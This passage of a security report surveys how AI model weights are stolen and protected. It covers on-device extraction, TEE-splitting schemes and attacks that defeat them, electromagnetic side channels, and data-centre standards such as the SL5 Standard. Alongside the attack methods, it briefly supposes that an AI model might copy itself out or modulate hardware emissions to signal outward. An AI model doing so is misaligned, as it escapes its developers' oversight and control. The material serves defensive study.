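A more recent count looks even worse. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched 63,121 apps from Google Play for models in TensorFlow Lite, the most common format on phones, and found 1,345 unencrypted models and only 21 encrypted ones. The search covered one format and relied partly on file names, so it would have missed encrypted models under unusual names, and the result doesn't prove that developers have become more careless. The researchers extracted 19 of the 21 encrypted models. Extracting one of them, from a skin-cancer app with more than 100,000 downloads, took about a minute.

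Large companies also ship readable models. Google's SafetyCore is an Android service that looks for nudity in pictures so that Google's messaging app can blur them. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, found its model as a plain file on a Pixel phone and used the weights to design altered pictures that the filter misjudged. Google had rounded the weights to 8 bits, which saves space but hides nothing, because the file also contains the numbers needed to convert them back. (The three work for a security vendor, Skyld AI, which benefits from such findings.)

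### Why the device has to decrypt the model

A manufacturer can make the model file much harder to steal. Encrypted storage protects the file if a thief removes the memory chip, but a decryption key stored inside the app is easy to find. Safer devices keep the key in separate hardware that uses it without revealing it. Android has let apps use such hardware since July 2013, according to *KeyDroid* (2025).

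A thief could still install modified software and use the hardware to decrypt the model. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the first program before running it, and each program then checks the next. The manufacturer also has to disable the debug ports, which engineers use during development to pause the processor and read its memory. Disabling them makes faulty devices harder to repair. A flaw in any of the signed programs can still let a thief bypass these protections.

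These measures protect the model until it runs. The processor then needs readable weights, and an ordinary phone keeps them in memory that the kernel, the core of the operating system, can read. *FlexServe* (2026) points out that an attacker who takes over the kernel can steal the weights while the model is running. The phone's owner may take over the kernel by jailbreaking the phone, which means removing the manufacturer's restrictions. *TZ-LLM* (2025) therefore proposes running language models inside TrustZone, the TEE in Arm processors.

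### Splitting the model between a TEE and an accelerator

Running the entire model in a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower, because most TEEs on user devices can't safely use the accelerator. Small devices also run out of memory, since their TEEs have only tens of kilobytes, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026). A vision model with five million one-byte weights would need 100 times the memory of a 50-kilobyte TEE. T-Slices, described in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), saves memory by loading and decrypting small pieces of the model one after another, but it doesn't give the TEE a faster processor.

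Researchers therefore tried hiding only part of the model in the TEE and running the rest on an exposed GPU, assuming that the exposed part would be of little use to a thief. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on five such schemes. Many manufacturers start from a public model and train it further on private data. In the paper's attack, the thief downloads the same public model, replaces its weights with the exposed ones where possible, and trains the result on the device's outputs for a small number of pictures.

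The researchers divided the stolen copy's accuracy at classifying new pictures by the accuracy of a copy made when the TEE hid the whole model, so a score of 1 means the exposed part did not help the thief. The averages in the table cover three models and four collections of pictures. The single test used ResNet-18 to sort photographs into 100 categories. The table also includes TEESlice, the researchers' own scheme.

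| Scheme | What the TEE hides | Copy's accuracy in one test | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.1% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.0% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights and the activation functions | 74.8% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers; the rest are rescaled | 79.3% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | The activation functions; the other layers are scrambled | 78.5% | 4.28 |
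| TEESlice | All privately trained layers and the activation functions | 10.9% | 1.23 |
| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 15.4% | 1.00 |

The five earlier schemes gave almost no protection. On average, ShadowNet was no better than leaving the model exposed, because the thief could unscramble 95 per cent of the model's weights by comparing them with the public model.

Hiding more of the model helps, but the manufacturer has to hide nearly all of it. Zhang and colleagues increased the hidden share in the four adjustable schemes until the thief did no better than against a fully hidden model. On average, this put 82 to 95 per cent of the calculations in the TEE, which removes most of the benefit of having a GPU. The right share was also hard to predict. When they hid the last layers of one classifier, the share needed was 39 per cent of the calculations for one collection of pictures and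 100 per cent for another.

### How TEESlice separates private weights from public ones

Training a public model on private data changes weights throughout the model, so any exposed layer may reveal something private. TEESlice avoids this by designating the public parts before private training starts.

1. The manufacturer chooses a public model as the backbone and never changes its weights.
2. It adds small private layers, called slices, between nearby layers of the backbone. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds into.
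3. It trains only the slices on the private data, along with a number for each slice that expresses its importance.
4. It removes the least important slices and trains the others again, as long as the accuracy stays within 1 per cent of the original model's.
5. On the device, the TEE runs the slices and the activation functions, and the GPU runs the rest of the backbone.

A thief who copies everything on the GPU gets a model that was already free to download. But the slices' results pass through the GPU too, and a thief who saw enough of them might work out the slices' weights. The TEE therefore disguises each value h by adding a random number r and keeping the remainder after division by a prime number p:

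e = (h + r) mod p

The GPU applies its layer g to e, and the TEE subtracts g(r) from the result. Suppose the layer multiplies by 3, p is 17, h is 5 and r is 14. The GPU receives 2, the remainder when 5 + 14 = 19 is divided by 17, and returns 6. The TEE subtracts 3 × 14 = 42 and gets −36, which is equivalent to 15 modulo 17, the correct value of 3 × 5. The 2 that the GPU receives reveals nothing about h, since any value of h could have produced it with a suitable r.

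The TEE also needs g(r), which takes as much work to calculate as running the layer on the real data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the TEE or the manufacturer could calculate it in advance. That suits a device that is idle most of the day, but a camera that analyses every frame would use up its supply of precomputed values. Reusing a random number is dangerous because a thief can subtract two values disguised with it and learn the difference between the originals. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines weaknesses in language-model schemes that prepare their noise in advance.

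TEESlice runs only about 5 per cent of the calculations in the TEE. Zhang and colleagues measured its speed on a desktop computer with an Intel TEE and an Nvidia GPU.

| Original model | Whole model in the TEE | TEESlice | Unprotected on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 images per second | 41 to 86 | 495 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.7 images per second | 47 to 65 | 289 |
| VGG-16 | 1.6 images per second | 42 to 73 | 103 |

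TEESlice was fast enough for live video in every test, but it lost between 29 and 92 per cent of the unprotected model's speed. The GPU's work took only 3 per cent of the running time, and the TEE's calculations and the transfers between the two took the rest. Accuracy usually changed little, although ResNet-18's fell from 79.9 to 76.8 per cent on the hardest dataset.

Even a fully hidden model can be copied by querying it, and TEESlice doesn't prevent this either. In the main tests, the thief could query the model with a number of pictures equal to less than 1 per cent of the original training data, whereas the device's owner can make as many queries as they like. The researchers repeated the attack with up to 30,000 pictures and still found no significant difference between TEESlice and hiding the whole model. The tests also assumed that the device reveals only its final answer and that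 the TEE itself doesn't leak. Repeated ciphertexts and electromagnetic signals both cast doubt on the second assumption.

### Attacks and replies since TEESlice

TEESlice needs a good public model to build on. A developer whose whole model is private can't expose any of it safely, so some schemes for language models scramble the weights instead. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains that the TEE gives the GPU only the scrambled weights, the GPU does the large multiplications, and the TEE then corrects the results. The scrambling has to be simple, because using the GPU would save no time if the correction took as long as the multiplication.

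A common way to hide a model's weights is to shuffle the columns of a weight matrix and multiply each column by a secret number. This hides the columns' positions and sizes but not their directions. For example, if a private column is (3, 4) and the secret number is 2, the GPU receives (6, 8), which points the same way. If the public model that the developer started from contains the column (3.1, 3.9), the angle between that column and (6, 8) is less than two degrees, so a thief can match the two and work out most of the scrambling. An attack called ArrowMatch compares scrambled columns with a public model's this way.

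ArrowCloak, designed to counter ArrowMatch, changes the directions of a matrix's columns by adding a shared secret vector to them before reordering them. But the shared vector leaves a simple pattern across the whole matrix, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* described how to use this pattern to break ArrowCloak. A month later, *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) described a general attack on the whole family of simple scrambling methods, along with two additions meant to stop it.

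A manufacturer should be cautious about relying on the latest additions, since earlier schemes also looked safe until someone tested them against a public model. Keeping the private weights off the GPU is easier to justify. For language models, Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a small LoRA add-on in the TEE and leaving the public model exposed. They tested TEESlice on one language model, BART. Stolen copies were right 55 per cent of the time, about the same as when the TEE hid everything, compared with 81 per cent without protection.

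### Hiding the electromagnetic signal

None of these schemes stops a thief from measuring the chip. Horváth and colleagues list several countermeasures that designers already use to protect encryption keys, but these are harder to apply to a neural network because it has millions of secret numbers, while a key is only a few dozen bytes.

Masking splits every secret into random parts that are meaningless on their own. A weight of 3 might become 200 and 59 in one run and 17 and 242 in the next, since both pairs add up to 259, which equals 3 in arithmetic modulo 256. The chip multiplies the input by each part and adds the results at the end. Because the chip never handles the 3 itself, a thief who guesses the weight can no longer predict the signal at any one moment.

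Masking at least doubles the multiplications and the memory for the weights. Activation functions add more overhead, because the chip can't determine whether a number is negative from one part alone. Masking also needs fresh random numbers for every run. A model with five million one-byte weights that processes 30 pictures a second would need 150 megabytes of random numbers every second. A thief can try to combine the signals from both parts, but noise makes this much harder. Without masking, a thief needs four times as many traces when the noise doubles. With two parts, the thief needs about 16 times as many.

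Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications in each run, so the thief doesn't know which moment belongs to which weight. BarraCUDA needed about 300,000 traces for an average 8-bit weight. If a multiplication could happen at any of 100 moments, a simple version of that attack would need about 10,000 times as many traces (100²), or 3 billion, which would take more than five years to record at 17 traces a second. A better attack adds up the signal from all 100 moments and needs only 100 times as many traces as BarraCUDA did, which would take about 20 days. These are idealised estimates, but they show that shuffling alone is weak protection against someone who owns the device. Shuffling also disrupts the regular memory access that makes accelerators fast.

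Chip designers can add noise by running meaningless calculations, but this drains the battery. They can also use dual-rail logic, in which two wires carry opposite values of each bit so that total activity stays constant. This needs roughly twice the circuitry, and a probe close to the chip may still pick up one wire more strongly than the other. A metal shield is cheaper and reduces the signal outside the casing, but the device's owner can remove it.

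Even perfect masking would protect only the weights. A large layer would still take longer than a small one, so an attack like TPUXtract could probably identify the layers. To hide them, the chip would have to run extra calculations so that different layers looked alike.

### Gemini on a customer's premises

Google also offers Gemini, its main family of large models, for servers in customers' own buildings, using Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing. Gemini's weights are far more valuable than those in most phones, and TEESlice would do little to protect them because Gemini has no public backbone. But these GPUs have their own TEE, so the whole model can run inside it at close to full speed.

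Attestation and link encryption can keep the weights from the customer's ordinary administrators. They are a less convincing defence against the customer as an organisation, which controls the building and can give an attacker weeks alone with a server. An owner has all the access that TEE.fail requires, although releasing the data key only to the GPU would avoid that attack. If the site has no internet connection, the key service also has to be inside the building, where Google can't easily cut off access.

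The remaining protection has to come from the contract. Google could forbid customers from opening the machines, require seals and inspections, and reserve the right to remove the hardware. A bank or hospital has good reason to comply, because it could be sued and lose the service. The terms would matter much less to a bribed technician, or to a government that controls the local courts.

### What to decide before shipping

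Huang later led a broader survey of models on phones, *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (2026), which concludes that existing defences give only partial protection and have significant drawbacks. It is therefore safest to assume, when deciding what to ship, that someone will eventually extract it.

A company can limit its loss from theft by shipping a smaller model that does only what the product needs. Most of the models Huang and colleagues extracted were under 30 megabytes. A smaller model may be less accurate, but a thief who copies it gets one feature rather than the company's best work. If the product uses a public model with a small private addition, the company can focus on protecting the addition.

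Developers can also keep the most valuable part of a model on a server. Sun and colleagues found 182 apps that used models on both the phone and a server. This keeps the server's weights away from the customer, but the feature needs a connection, responds more slowly and may have to send private data to the server. Customers can still copy the model's behaviour by asking it questions. Zhao and colleagues cite work that used this method to reach performance similar to GPT-3.5's with minimal resources.

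For the part that does ship, the company should encrypt each device's file with a different key, so that a stolen key opens only one file. Shared keys and files make one theft much more damaging. The 18 different encrypted models that Sun and colleagues extracted appeared in 347 apps, and the most widely shared encrypted model was in 81. Even with separate keys, the decrypted weights are the same on every device, so a thief who copies them from one device has the whole model.

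Remote revocation is similarly limited, because the company can't revoke a readable copy of the weights once a thief has extracted one. A device can ask a server for permission to decrypt its model, perhaps once a week, and the company can refuse if someone has reported the device stolen or its attestation looks wrong. Frequent checks leave a thief less time to extract the weights, but they also make it more likely that an internet outage will disable an honest customer's device, such as a medical scanner in a remote clinic.

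A watermark can help a company prove that a rival's model is stolen. THEMIS adds one by editing the model's weights, without any training, so that a secret mark on a picture, such as a small square, makes the model give a particular wrong answer. The owner can then test a suspicious app without seeing its weights. Huang and colleagues treat a match on more than 40 per cent of the marked pictures as evidence of copying, and in their tests the marked models matched on at least 80 per cent. With plenty of suitable data, the watermark reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. Without labels or data from the original model, it reduced it by up to 12.8 points.

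This kind of watermark is a deliberate error, which is a serious drawback in some products. In the skin-cancer app, the secret mark made the model label a melanoma as something else, such as an ordinary mole. A thief may also be able to remove the watermark by training the model further. Huang and colleagues did not test this, because TensorFlow Lite models are normally read-only. But THEMIS itself makes them editable, and Guyomard and colleagues converted SafetyCore's model into a trainable form.

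Watermarks are most useful against companies that sell a stolen model openly. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same model licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. A model's owner can download such apps, test them for the watermark and go to court, but can't test a copy that a thief uses only in private.

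## Data centres designed against state attackers

A developer that keeps its best model in a data centre can control who gets near the hardware, which it can't do when a model runs on a phone or a camera. But the usual security standards offer little help against a foreign intelligence service. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the most widely used standards with the needs of a data centre where one company trains its own models. It finds that many existing controls are still useful but that there are several important gaps.

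### What existing standards leave out

Most standards are written for data centres where the important traffic passes in and out through a firewall that can inspect it. In a training cluster, far more data flows between the accelerators, over links that have no inspection points. Monitoring tools made for ordinary companies may not keep up with the volume. Operators are also tempted to continue a training run after an alarm, because stopping to investigate wastes expensive computing time.

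The foundation also found that existing standards don't do enough to control access to the systems that store checkpoints. A cluster regularly saves checkpoints of a partly trained model so that it can resume training after a failure, and each one is a portable copy of the weights.

For side channels, the most important gap is in protection against emanations, the signals that leak from working equipment. According to the foundation, data-centre standards rarely recommend enough of this protection outside classified settings. A company could therefore meet every standard it usually follows and still be vulnerable to the kind of attack that used an antenna to recover a model's architecture through a concrete wall.

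NIST has begun to write guidance for AI data centres, but its first draft, SP 800-239, covers only the computing environment. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) leaves the site perimeter, the building, the staff and the supply chain to a separate project. An operator could follow the draft fully and still let a technician attach an interposer to a server. The guidance is voluntary, but according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, lawyers at the firm Wiley expect parts of it to enter government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have.

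A European specification published in June 2026 has a similar emphasis. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that it requires operators to protect models in storage, in transit and during processing, and to isolate users of a shared accelerator from one another. These requirements are sensible, but none of them covers who can physically enter the data centre.

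### The SL5 Standard and its assumed attacker

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, try to fill these gaps for the most valuable models. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips, and leaves the rest to existing government standards. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

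The assumed attacker is a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states, comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They can spend years on the theft and up to $1 billion, about 13 times the reported cost of training GPT-4. Such an attacker can buy the victim's model of server to practise on, and can place someone in a job long before needing them. Expensive equipment is no obstacle. (RAND's SL3 controls, by comparison, address organised criminals and insiders.)

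The first defence is an air gap. The SL5 Network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, so an attacker abroad has to get a person, a device or infected data inside. The network can span several sites, including offices. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose it to someone tapping the cable.

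Within this network, the weights stay in Weight Enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single site and contains the machines that need to read the weights to train the model, run it or study its internals. Only tested and signed programs can run there, and nobody can write and run code interactively. This counters the simplest insider theft, in which an employee opens the weights with a debugging tool and copies the file. The employee would first need a program that copies the weights to pass testing and be signed.

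Researchers can run code in the rest of the network without a full human review, as long as the code stays in a confined environment with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write much of this code, and they treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre as another kind of insider. They haven't yet set out defences specific to that threat, but say many of the defences against states would also help.

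The air gap also keeps customers out. The design is mainly intended for a company close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

### How slow the exit has to be

Some data has to leave an enclave, or the model would be useless. The standard therefore requires a cap on outgoing data, enforced in hardware so that an administrator or a hacker can't raise it in software. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft, because the time needed depends only on size and speed:

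time = size of the weights / outgoing speed.

Transferring 1 terabyte of weights at a cap of 1 megabyte per second takes 10¹² / 10⁶ = 1 million seconds, or about 12 days. At 10 kilobytes per second, it takes 100 million seconds, or a little over three years.

Three years may not be long enough, because the assumed attacker can spend years and may not need the whole file. In RAND's worst case, the attacker takes only a quarter of the weights, at 4 bits each, which reduces a terabyte to 125 gigabytes. The table also shows how much text each cap allows through, at about four bytes per token. The slowest cap is RAND's earlier example of 400 kilobytes an hour.

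| Outgoing cap | 1 TB of weights | 125 GB of compressed, partial weights | Text allowed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 12 days | 1.4 days | 250,000 tokens per second |
| 10 kB per second | 3.2 years | 145 days | 2,500 tokens per second |
| 400 kB per hour | 285 years | 36 years | 28 tokens per second |

The last column shows the downside of the protection. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of its model as researchers, and each writes 50 tokens a second. Sending all their output out of the enclave would take 200 kilobytes a second, which is fast enough to move a terabyte in 58 days. To stay within 10 kilobytes a second, the company could let only one token in 20 leave the enclave.

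Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to work within the cap on output. The enclave can discard the model's intermediate reasoning and send out only the answer, or summarise many results before releasing them. It can also send out a short plan for an experiment, for a less capable model outside to carry out in detail. Systems that need a lot of the model's output can move inside the enclave, where the cap doesn't apply.

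The standard leaves each organisation to choose a cap based on the size of its model and the time it wants to gain, and lists the right threshold as an open question. An organisation with several enclaves should add up their caps, because a thief with access to all of them could take a different part of the model from each. The authors also warn that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the necessary output, so it does little to protect small models or know-how.

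The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. A person who takes a minute to walk out with a terabyte moves data at nearly 17 gigabytes a second, more than 1.6 million times the cap of 10 kilobytes a second. Guards can't forbid all drives, because the standard requires encrypted physical media for transfers between enclaves that would exceed the cap. Drives full of weights may therefore leave the building legitimately.

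The protection then depends on who holds the key and who handles the drive. Version 0.1 calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" during such transfers, but it has no controls of its own for storing, tracking or destroying media and relies on existing government standards for most of these basics. Failed disks need the same care because they may still hold readable data if their encryption was flawed. An operator can avoid this risk by destroying them on site.

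### Shielded rooms and racks

All the network's hardware, and every desk where anyone can use the network, must be in what the standard calls a Red Zone. The rules for these rooms come from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on facilities for highly classified information. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that keeps out intruders and blocks sound. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them.

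Motion sensors and alarms protect the room when it is empty. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if protected material is locked in approved containers and within five if it is in the open. The shorter limit presumably applies to a data centre, since a running server can't be locked in a safe. A burglar who could read the weights and copy them at 1 gigabyte per second would get 300 gigabytes in five minutes, so a fast response by guards can't be the only defence.

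To defend against measurements from outside, the standard calls for TEMPEST protection, the US government's name for measures against leaking signals. Shielding in the walls stops radio signals, and power-smoothing equipment hides the changes in current that a probe on a power cable would pick up. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned from the room because they could pick up signals or conversations inside the shield and carry them out.

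The racks in a Weight Enclave also need their own shielding, in case the attacker is already in the room. The specification is a reduction of 100 decibels for frequencies between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. Decibels are a logarithmic scale, and for the strength of a field the reduction is

10^(100/20) = 100,000 times.

In the far field, an antenna one metre from a shielded rack would therefore pick up roughly the same signal as one 100 kilometres from an unshielded rack. The attacker would need 10 billion times as many traces (100,000²), so *Kraken*'s search for a single weight from one metre would take 2 × 10¹⁶ traces instead of 2 million. Recording them at a thousand a second would take more than 600,000 years.

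A real rack would probably do worse, because it needs openings for cables and cooling, and technicians have to open the door for repairs. The authors are unsure whether the full 100 decibels is necessary. Their second reason for the shielding is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send a message out.

Specialists disagree about how much of this an operator can add later. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it, and sometimes the only option. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* is more optimistic about side channels. It argues that the cost of manufacturing the components doesn't rule out any of the necessary defences, but that someone has to keep inspecting enclosures for tampering.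 Both can be right, because it is easier to install a shielded rack in an existing hall than to build a continuous barrier around the hall.

### Who may enter, and with whom

Every entrance to a Red Zone has a vestibule with two doors that can't be open at the same time. A visitor has to prove their identity in more than one way, and sensors check that only one person has entered. This stops someone from following an employee through the door. The identity checks would also make a borrowed card much less useful than Ding's badge was at Google.

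A state may instead recruit someone who is allowed in. The standard therefore sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary company access at level 1 to custodians of the weights at level 5. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. At levels 4 and 5, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

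The duties also increase with the level. People at level 3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs, and those at level 4 must give notice of their travel. Custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave. These rules give an employer a chance to notice changes in someone's circumstances, which a check at hiring can't do. But they depend largely on honest answers, and a trained agent will have prepared a consistent story.

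For this reason, the standard requires two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, so that nobody works alone. Only level 5 custodians may enter without an escort. A custodian must stay beside anyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, throughout their visit. This two-person integrity is the most direct defence against interposer attacks such as TEE.fail, which require somebody to open a server.

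Two-person integrity makes recruitment harder but not impossible. Suppose a state has recruited one custodian in 50, and the operator pairs custodians at random. About one pair in 25 will include a spy, but only about one in 2,500 will be made up of two spies. A patient attacker would try to get two spies onto the same shift, so the operator should keep changing the pairs. The second person also has to understand the work well enough to recognise a device that shouldn't be there.

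Dual authorisation applies the same idea to commands. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights or their keys, and at least one must be a custodian if the operation involves the weights. Cryptography can enforce this by splitting a key between two people, much as masking splits a weight, so a bribed administrator who steals one part learns nothing about the key.

Because every desk on the network is inside a Red Zone, researchers below level 5 need an escort to work at one. If 300 of them came in each day and one custodian could watch ten, escorting them would occupy 30 custodians almost full-time. The company could promote more people to level 5, but a larger group is harder to vet well and gives attackers more people to try to recruit.

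### Chips that resist tampering

Someone who gets past the doors may attack the accelerator itself. The standard requires encryption on all links between accelerators, which protects against interposers, and calls for each accelerator to protect its memory from its own server. Encrypted data would go directly into the accelerator, which would block the server's access to its memory before decrypting the data. The accelerator would then encrypt the results before restoring access. This would protect the weights even from an attacker who controlled the server.

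To counter attackers who open the chip, the standard calls for sensors that detect tampering and suggests that the chip could then erase its sensitive data. It leaves the exact mechanism to each organisation. Current products fall short of this because their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop.

Signed programs are also vulnerable to what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack. One approved operation might copy a block of memory, and another might send a block of results to the server. Each is harmless when used as intended, but a compromised server could run them in an order that sends out the weights. The chip could refuse to run operations in any order that the owner hasn't approved. Alternatively, programmers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that no combination of these leaks data.

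An attacker could also tamper with a chip before delivery. The standard calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests. Buyers also have to test a sample of accelerators to check that the security features work. Small samples easily miss rare alterations. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 have been altered, a test of 500 has about a 40 per cent chance of including an altered one. A well-made back door might pass the tests anyway, and the authors acknowledge that one added during manufacture can bypass every other protection. They therefore want chipmakers to guard against tampering during design and production.

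### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a more restrictive design for special-purpose buildings that would run finished models at SL5 and do no training. Much of the SL5 Standard's complexity comes from researchers' constant need to change programs and run experiments. A data centre that only runs finished models can avoid most of that complexity.

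RAND's design divides the system into strictly separate parts, so that an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically gain access to the others. It also uses data diodes, which are links that carry data in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Questions could enter through one diode and answers leave through another, and nobody could send commands in through the outgoing diode. That diode would presumably still need a limit on its data rate, because it could carry weights as well as answers.

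Engineers would use formal verification for the most critical components and for the rules for messages between the separate parts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification, whereas testing checks only the cases that somebody thought to try. Such proofs are practical for small systems that rarely change, which is one reason to keep the software fixed and leave out unnecessary features. But a proof covers only what the specification describes, so it doesn't rule out other threats, such as a bribed guard.

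Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in their March slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young set out to protect an AI data centre from a state attacker. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed every step in the centre's work, and removed as many steps as they could. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and very few people on site. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside", which challenges the SL5 Standard's method of extending NIST's catalogue.

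Without a network, the weights would presumably have to arrive on physical media, and staff would have to control those deliveries as strictly as drives leaving the building. Deliveries should be rare if the model stays fixed, but every improvement to it would require another one, so the data centre would often run an older version than the developer's own researchers use.

Repairs are a bigger problem, because each one brings a technician and new parts inside, and Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. An operator could install spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place until a scheduled visit. If three of 10,000 failed each day and a supervised team came once a month, about 90, or less than 1 per cent, would be out of use by each visit. A service that answers questions can tolerate that, but during training a single failed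 machine can halt the whole run.

| | SL5 Standard | RAND's secure inference data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training, research and internal use of models | Running finished models |
| Software | Changes often; tested and signed inside enclaves | Fixed |
| Connections | No outside networks; encrypted links between sites | Limited, with one-way links |
| People | Custodians in pairs; everyone else escorted | Restricted physical access |
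| Readiness | Needs accelerators with features still missing today | RAND says proven technologies are enough |

Comer and Young's version would also give up constant availability. They describe the service as "delay-tolerant, intermittent", so it would suit analysts who can wait for a report better than it would suit users of a public chatbot. RAND accepts that the design's limits rule out general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND says operators could build such centres now, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so nobody yet knows how well one would work in practice.

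### Vetting without a government

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough. They call their five levels the best approximation of government clearance feasible in the private sector, and say that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws to do better. A company can search only sources it can lawfully access, whereas a government can check a candidate's contacts against its own intelligence.

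Government clearance is no guarantee either, since Aldrich Ames and Edward Snowden both had clearances. Requiring it would also make hiring harder. AI companies employ many foreign citizens, and it is unclear what screening would be equivalent for people whose records are abroad. Monitoring at the higher levels may conflict with privacy law in states such as California and Illinois.

Under the standard, a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that a Red Zone meets the rules. The authors ask whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The question is fair, because the same person may be under pressure to open the building on time. An outside inspector would help, but would have to enter the building and would learn a great deal about its defences.

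### Training across several sites

The largest training runs may need more electricity than one site can supply, so companies may want to spread them over several. The standard makes this very difficult because it forbids direct network links between enclaves. A fast link would defeat the purpose of the bandwidth cap, since transferring a terabyte takes only 80 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a common speed for a single network connection.

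The authors suggest, as a speculative example, that sites could train separately and exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives. The volume of data is manageable, since a van carrying 100 terabytes a day moves more than a gigabyte per second on average. The wait between deliveries is the problem. In ordinary training, accelerators exchange results at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the sites would go 8,640 steps between exchanges. Some training methods may tolerate that, but others would probably produce a worse model or none at all.

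The disagreement is about how far to trust encryption devices. If two of them in series can withstand a state's attack, an encrypted cable may well be safer than a daily courier with a copy of the model. If a state can compromise both, through a flaw or by tampering in the factory, it could steal the weights within minutes. Thiergart and colleagues list this as one of their three main open questions and ask for evidence on either side. They would prefer the devices certified to a higher standard that government agencies can use, if a company could get them.

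### Whether the chips will exist in time

The SL5 Task Force's deadline leaves little time for new hardware. Chipmakers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory, and the task force says these features take years to develop. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, still rely on the main processor's TEE to isolate their memory and check programs. The link encryption in Nvidia's newer Rubin generation doesn't meet the requirement for tamper protection.

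Researchers have shown that part of the goal is possible with Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design cited by Thiergart and colleagues, in which the accelerator's security doesn't depend on the main processor. It isn't certain that a manufacturer will sell such a chip by 2028. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that only a few companies make the key AI hardware, which gives buyers little bargaining power. A single AI company may struggle to get tamper sensors that other customers don't want to pay for.

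*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a more radical solution, a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant box. The box would have no general-purpose software and would accept only a few kinds of request. This would remove many of the weaknesses of TEEs, which the agenda says were not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. But the module would require new hardware, so it seems even less likely to be ready by the deadline.

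The alternative is to use existing chips and keep attackers away from them. RAND's claim that its design needs only proven technologies fits this approach. The approach is reasonable for a small building with few visitors, but it gets weaker as the site grows, because more hardware means more deliveries and repairs.

### The cost in speed

The task force says it wants security that allows for competition and fast innovation, but the standard doesn't estimate how much it would slow research or what it would cost. The rules inside Weight Enclaves would probably slow research the most. Someone studying a model's internals may want to change a program many times a day, and each version would need testing and a signature. The less restricted network outside the enclaves helps only with work that doesn't require access to the weights.

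A sceptic can reasonably doubt that any company would accept such isolation if its rivals didn't. IAPS adds that companies will tend to spend too little on preventing theft of their weights, because they bear only part of the damage, which also extends to national security and other companies. Current practice is far from the standard. In the talk *Security*, its lead author said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, although she expected this to become less common.

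Comer and Young are more hopeful. They report that designers can balance security and usability if they study what users need. Removing unneeded functions early avoids some arguments later. However, their example is a centre that runs a fixed model, and a research laboratory has far more needs that conflict with security.

As a compromise, the SL5 Task Force proposes that companies build the slow parts now and postpone the daily restrictions until their models require them. This keeps the early cost down, but a patient state could use the delay. An agent hired in 2026 might be a custodian by 2029, and the state could plant an implant in an ordinary server years before it is guarded. A company that plans to switch to SL5 in six months would have to vet its existing staff and inspect or replace its existing machines.
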